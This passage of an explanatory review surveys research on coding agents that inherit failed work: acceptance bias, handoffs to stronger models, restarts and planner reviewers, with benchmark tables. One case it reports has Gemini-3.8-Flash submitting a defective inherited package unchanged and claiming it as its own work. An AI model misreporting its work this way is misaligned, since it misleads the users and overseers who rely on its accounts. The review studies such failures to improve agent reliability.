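| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 88.4% | 27.5% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 87.3% | 23.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 77.6% | 14.4% | 88.2% |

Every agent scored lower with the nearly finished code than with none, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, where the inherited work included installed software and running programs, the drop was 20.6 to 34.9 points. From a clean start, the agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the failing tests, so most of those tests were within their abilities.

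All of the agents inspected the old work and were free to discard it, but no DeepSWE continuation did. Failed continuations kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the predecessor had written. Agents that inherited files also often opened, but rarely edited, files that the correct solution changes and the predecessor had left alone. They edited at least one such file in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start.

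In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model passed when given a clean start. It read the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without altering a file. In its closing message, it claimed the package as its own work.

Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. The agent infers what remains to be done from the existing work instead of comparing that work with the request. Self-justification is a poor explanation, as it was for the search agents that treated a previous assistant's notes like their own. A likelier one is that the agent adopts the interpretation of the task already present in the code. If the predecessor misread the request, its tests may share the misreading and pass despite the error. Li and colleagues also cite research from 2004 in which human developers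 showed a similar bias towards software they were reusing.

The design rules out several other causes of the gap. Both starts used the same tasks, request, instructions, budget and hidden tests, so harder tasks cannot explain it. The gap appeared with all three predecessors' work. Two people checked that each earlier attempt was coherent and that the hidden tests matched the request. Running out of steps does not explain the gap either, because the analysis of individual tests includes only runs that an agent chose to submit, and four of the five agents typically took fewer steps from a predecessor's work than from a clean start.

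Two doubts remain. First, an agent that finds unsaved changes in a user's project may reasonably assume that the user wants to keep them, and the researchers did not try a prompt saying that an earlier attempt had failed. Second, some of the loss comes from agents trying and failing to repair the defect rather than accepting it. GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to fix it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three of the other agents did so in at most 2 of 30.

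These agents received no bad news about the inherited work, so they were not escalating their commitment in the usual sense. The result still matters for failing plans because it shows that a new model with an empty history can carry on the old plan if the plan remains in the files.

### New model or cleared history

Developers often hand a struggling run to a stronger model. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the switch alone achieves. On SWE-bench Verified, a cheaper model began each repair, and a stronger one from the same company took over at one of seven preset points. The stronger model received either the full history and the edited files or only the edited files. For comparison, the researchers calculated the cost of abandoning the first attempt and having the stronger model start again from the original files.

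| What the stronger model receives | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover (cheaper model alone) | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| History and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Original files, no history | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The rows of the table split the gain into three steps. For Claude, switching to the new model added 8.5 percentage points, clearing the history added another 3.2, and resetting the files added another 6.8. For GPT, the same steps added 8.8, 12.2 and 4.0 points. In both pairs, more than half of the possible gain came from the last two steps, which removed what the cheaper model had left behind.

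The division is approximate. The last row uses the stronger model's ordinary success rate, since restarting from the original files is the same as an ordinary run. The size of each part might also differ if the changes were made in another order, and the experiment did not include the cheaper model continuing with its own history cleared. The switches happened whether or not the first model was stuck, so the figures apply to handovers in general more than to handovers from a stuck model.

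Clearing the history can also hurt performance, as it did when the stronger model went first and the cheaper one took over. The cheaper Claude model recovered 28% of the stronger model's advantage without the history and 50% with it. For GPT, the figures were 53% and 79%. If length alone made histories harmful, removing them should have helped in both directions, so their content seems to matter more.

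Clearing the history also means that the new agent has to rediscover things. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) use the title term for the extra work a successor has to do when the handover leaves something out, such as inspecting the same files or repeating checks. In the GPT pair, runs averaged 17 steps when the stronger model took over with the history and 25 without it. A fresh invoice agent might well start with the rounding function, because it no longer has the one result that ruled that function out. A one-line note would pass on that result without the long series of edits, which the new agent might copy.

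Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use a clean restart in *SWE-Router*. A cheap model works for a few turns, and a trained predictor estimates whether it will succeed. If the estimate is low, a stronger model starts over from the original request without seeing the cheap model's work, partly because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to adopt its mistakes. The system reduced the cost of reaching a given success rate, but Son and colleagues did not compare it with a version that passes the history to the stronger model. Its best-performing setting also decides after three turns, before a run has had much time to get stuck.

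### What a restart has to beat

A restart is one of the alternatives in the first section's test, so it is worthwhile only if *qW* − *D* exceeds *pV* − *C*. Suppose an agent has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget, a successful repair is worth $10, and a thousand tokens cost 2 cents. Of 100 runs on similar tasks, none finish within 20,000 tokens, 30 succeed within 55,000, and another 15 succeed between 55,000 and 75,000.

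If nothing sets the present run apart, its chance of success is 45%. A fresh run would have only 55,000 tokens left, so its chance is 30%. Say that continuing takes another 40,000 tokens on average and restarting takes 50,000, because the new run has to repeat the early investigation. Then

continuing is worth 0.45 × $10 − $0.80 = $3.70, and

restarting is worth 0.30 × $10 − $1.00 = $2.00.

The cost of the first 20,000 tokens cancels out as before, but the progress made with them and the budget they used up still count. Restarting becomes the better choice once the current run's chance of success, given the evidence, falls below 28%. For the invoice agent after step 11, that chance is about zero, so continuing would be worth −$0.80 and restarting would be clearly better.

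Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, compared continuing with restarting using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. They stopped some runs at 20,000 tokens, replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, and held the total budget fixed. Continuing was better in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and stopping policy, meaning it did at least as well on both success and cost and better on at least one. Half of those combinations had budgets so small that a fresh run could almost never finish, but continuing was also better in 111 of the 112 combinations with the two larger budgets.

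The main reason is that the evidence was too weak. After 20,000 tokens, the researchers' predictors could separate hard tasks from easy ones, but they were no better than chance at predicting which of two attempts at the same task would succeed. If the same model restarts a hard task, the task is still hard and there is less money left to complete it. However, these predictors were fairly simple, and an agent's record sometimes contains a result as decisive as the invoice agent's, so the finding does not rule out restarts in such cases.

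Srinivasan and colleagues found an advantage in continuing, while *SWE-Residual* found that a clean start was much better, but they tested different conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues interrupted runs that might still have succeeded and counted the interruption against the restart. In *SWE-Residual*, every inherited state came from a finished attempt that had failed, and a clean start had the same budget as a continuation.

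In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to restart agents without losing useful work. When a small monitor predicts failure, the same model begins again with an empty history, the original files, a fresh budget and a tool that can display, apply or remove the old run's edits. None of the edits are applied at the start, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. Wang and colleagues preferred edits to a written summary because they had noticed that summaries tied the new run to the old reasoning.

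With Qwen3.6-27B and the more sensitive of two alarm settings, a restart that kept the old edits raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart, without those edits, reached 66.8%.

| Per 100 runs | Cold restart | Restart with old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 39 | 39 |
| Failing runs rescued | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs lost | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Net gain in tasks solved | 0.2 | 5.2 |
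| Extra tokens, compared with no intervention | 18% | 44% |

About 16 of the 39 stopped runs would have succeeded if allowed to continue. A cold restart discarded their nearly correct work and, in over a quarter of cases, failed to reproduce it. Avoiding those losses accounts for three of the five points separating the two methods, and additional rescues account for the other two.

Across three models and two alarm settings, restarting with the old edits solved 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points more tasks than letting every run finish, but used 20.5% to 43.8% more tokens. Some of the extra tokens are used because the old run continues until its edits settle, so that the tool does not offer a half-finished change. Wang and colleagues did not test other uses of the same tokens, such as a second full attempt at some of the tasks.

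Old edits helped here but hurt in *SWE-Residual*. One difference is that many of the stopped runs were on track to succeed. Another is that the agent had to choose to apply the edits and knew that the attempt that produced them had been stopped. Giving the same agent the same flawed edits, sometimes already applied and sometimes as an option, would show how much the presentation matters.

### Advice from a second model

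A reviewer adds a new opinion without changing the history, the files or the model doing the work. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this opinion just before the agent first edits the program's source code, a median of 60% of the way through their recorded runs. The scaffold blocks the edit and sends the task and the record so far to a second model, the planner, which writes one repair plan. The agent then continues with the plan added to its prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner, the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% alone.

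The researchers also took 223 of the agent's failed runs, restored each to a point before the first edit, and varied what the agent received.

| Added to the restored run | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 (4.0%) |
| A prompt to reconsider its last reasoning | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan from the agent's own model, in a separate call | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
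| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

Plans from a separate call to the same model helped hardly more than adding no plan, even though that call had no earlier decision or work of its own to defend. The benefit came from a planner with better ideas. This fits the explanation that agents persist because they have no other theory, and it suggests that much of the gain from a strong reviewer comes from using a strong model.

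Patel and colleagues then gave the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans to agents that started over with the original files, no history and a full budget. These agents recovered 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 for agents that resumed, but made twice as many model calls. Once an agent had a good plan, its old history did not seem to hinder it much. The researchers still propose that earlier conjectures can make an agent less likely to adopt a new plan, but they have not tested this. They suggest an experiment that hides the conjectures from the history but keeps the commands and results. This is worth doing because, in the comparison above, the loss of useful facts could have offset the benefit of forgetting bad conjectures.

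Reviewers can also make agents perform worse. When given plans from a weaker planner, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the agent failed 26 of 178 tasks that it had originally solved, compared with 10 when it resumed without a plan. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 periodically corrects the agent. The corrections raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

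More frequent review is not clearly better either. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, a periodic overseer that also used GPT-5.6 Sol reached 67.6%, not significantly above the 65.0% from a single plan, while the reviewer's cost rose from $26 to $232. If the reported escalation between two o4-mini peers replicates, it would also show that a second agent does not necessarily act as a critic.

### How far the comparison with people holds

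Replacing a manager does not reliably end a failing project, and the agent results suggest the same is true of replacing an agent. A successor with no stake in a plan can still adopt it from the files or the history. Whether the plan changes depends partly on what the successor sees and how capable it is.

A new manager can gain by blaming losses on a predecessor, but an agent gets no comparable reward for discarding inherited code, and in *SWE-Residual* no DeepSWE continuation discarded it. A new manager also usually knows that the project is in trouble, and may have been appointed for that reason. The agents in that benchmark had no such warning, so they are more like a manager who takes over a project that appears finished than one brought in to rescue a failing project.

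A developer can also restore a project's original files in seconds and give the same model another attempt with no memory of the first, or keep a copy of the old work and give the new run access to it. Companies cannot reset a project this way. Denver could not recover the years it had spent on its baggage system, and whoever took charge had to start from what the city had already built.
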